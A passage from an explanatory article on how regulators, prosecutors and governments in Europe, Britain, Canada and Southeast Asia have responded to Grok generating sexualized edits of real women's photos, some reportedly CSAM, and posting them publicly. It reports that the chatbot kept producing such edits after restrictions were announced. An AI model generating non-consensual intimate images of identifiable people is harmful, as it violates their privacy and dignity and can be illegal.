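Under the GDPR, releasing photo editing without adequate safeguards or a proper risk assessment could itself be a violation. If xAI did so, that could be easier to prove than harm to particular women. The Irish regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaching data protection principles or processing personal data without a legal basis, and less for failures of safeguards or assessment. It can also order a company to stop using data in a certain way, which could mean switching off edits of people's photos throughout the EU.

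### Criminal law for the requester

Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of another adult without consent, or to ask for one. Parliament passed the law in 2025, but it was not yet in force during the surge on X. Sharing such an image was already a crime, but a user who requested one could have argued that Grok's account, rather than the user, had shared it. Because the request itself is now a crime, prosecutors don't have to decide who published the image, a question that the Take It Down Act leaves open.

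British law also covers more kinds of pictures than the American statute. It treats breasts, buttocks or genitals as exposed if they are visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. The see-through edit would therefore count, as would one showing the person in lingerie. A bikini covers about as much as underwear, but a court could treat it differently because people wear bikinis in public.

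Canadian politicians have argued over the same boundary. In April 2026, they accepted a proposal from Andrew Lawton, a Conservative, to amend Bill C-16, a criminal justice bill, to cover AI-generated intimate images and "nearly nude" ones. They rejected a wider proposal from Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party that would have added sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as a woman in a transparent swimsuit or covered in bruises. Gazan's version comes closer to covering what people did with Grok, because some users asked it to add blood and bruises to women's photos. But "humiliating" is a vague word for a criminal law, and prosecutors could apply it to political satire.

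Punishing the people who request these images is slow. Irish police had 200 investigations into images made with Grok by January 14 and 244 by March 3, about half of them concerning CSAM. For each image of an adult, the police may have to identify an anonymous account, find out where its owner lives and establish that the person shown did not consent. They can do this for only a small fraction of the images a chatbot can make in a day. Criminal law may still deter people who have something to lose, and it is the main way to punish the most persistent abusers.

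### The French investigation

French prosecutors are investigating X itself. On January 2, French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors as "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over claims that it had manipulated its algorithms and fraudulently extracted data, and they widened the case to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On February 3, their cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency.

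The prosecutors also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on April 20. Musk didn't attend. The prosecutors said that absences would not stop the investigation. According to a March report in Le Monde, they suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. On January 6, X's head of product boasted of record engagement, but that doesn't show that anyone planned the controversy.

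A search may turn up internal messages that a company would not volunteer, and these could show what managers knew before December 28. But the case also covers many other issues. A dispute about algorithms could delay any charges over the images, and it helps X's defenders call the investigation political.

### Blocking access

Three countries in Southeast Asia blocked Grok in January, long before any investigation could finish. Indonesia went first, on January 10, and restored access 22 days later. Malaysia followed on January 11 and lifted its block after 12 days, when X said it had added safety measures. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 under its laws on child pornography and cybercrime, and lifted the block five days later, after xAI committed to removing certain tools.

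The blocks may have helped to get those commitments, since losing several countries in a week is costly and embarrassing. But X had announced new worldwide restrictions on January 14, while many other governments were also threatening action, so nobody can tell how much any one block contributed.

It is also unclear whether the three governments got what they were promised. Reuters and CBS News still obtained sexualized edits from Grok between January 26 and 28, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. Neither outlet ran its tests in those two countries, so the versions there may have been stricter.

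Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on January 9 and requested improvements, but X had not replied a week later. Japan's AI law has no penalties for ignoring such a request.

Blocking works better on a standalone tool than on an embedded chatbot. An internet provider can cut off Grok's website without affecting anything else. But it can't easily remove Grok's replies from X, because the connection is encrypted and the provider sees only that someone is using X. A government that wants to stop Grok's public replies must get X to do it or block all of X.

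### The charge of censorship

A possible British ban on X was contentious. On January 9, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images "disgraceful" and said he had asked for all options to be considered. Musk replied the next day that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it "fascist". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US Congress, called for sanctions against Britain if it banned X. Vergnolle writes that the US administration has also put intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

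Musk and Luna have a point about a ban on the whole network, because millions of people in Britain who use X for lawful speech would lose it over what others did with one feature. In February, Ofcom said that the law set "a high bar" for blocking a site and that it was unlikely to seek blocking orders routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression. A court would have to approve any block and find it proportionate. Ofcom has not announced an application to block X.

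The claim that the images are only an excuse is harder to assess. Critics can point out that the French case began over a different issue, and that people also made bikini pictures with Gemini and ChatGPT without drawing a similar response. But there were fewer of those pictures, as far as anyone can tell, and the companies' own accounts did not post them under women's photos. Concern about Grok also extended beyond the governments that had already clashed with Musk. In January, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI about it.

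European officials answer that these pictures are not a matter of opinion. The Commission called them "illegal" and "appalling", and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned that the EU would act if the companies did not, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission president criticises X over spread of deepfakes*. Lawmakers argue in the text of the new ban that it is a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows anything the person has agreed to, and requires only reasonable safeguards for general-purpose tools.

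That is a good answer for nude images, because very little political or artistic speech depends on a realistic nude of someone who objects. It is less convincing for the systemic risk duty, which covers lawful content and concerns as broad as mental well-being. A company that fears a fine of 6% of its turnover may remove lawful satire to be safe. The Commission could reduce that danger by focusing on how X tested and released Grok's editing features instead of on which pictures it should have removed.

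### What authorities have decided so far

By early December 2026, the Canadian privacy commissioner appeared to be the only regulator outside the United States to have completed an investigation of Grok's images and found a violation. No regulator appears to have fined X or xAI over the images. The European Commission fined X €120 million in 2025, but for other breaches, including refusing to share data with researchers. Ofcom has set aside part of its case without a finding, and the three national blocks ended within about three weeks. As far as the public record shows, the rest of Ofcom's case is still open, as are the Commission's investigation, the British and Irish data protection inquiries and the French criminal case.

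Ofcom said in February that such investigations typically take months, and its own is now almost eleven months old. The Commission usually takes longer. It fined X two years after opening that earlier case, and it took about 31 months to reach preliminary findings on Meta's scam advertisements. If the Grok investigation takes as long as the Meta one, the Commission would issue preliminary findings in about August 2028. The Commission's order that X preserve its records on Grok runs only until the end of December 2026, so the Commission will have to extend the order or obtain what it needs before then.
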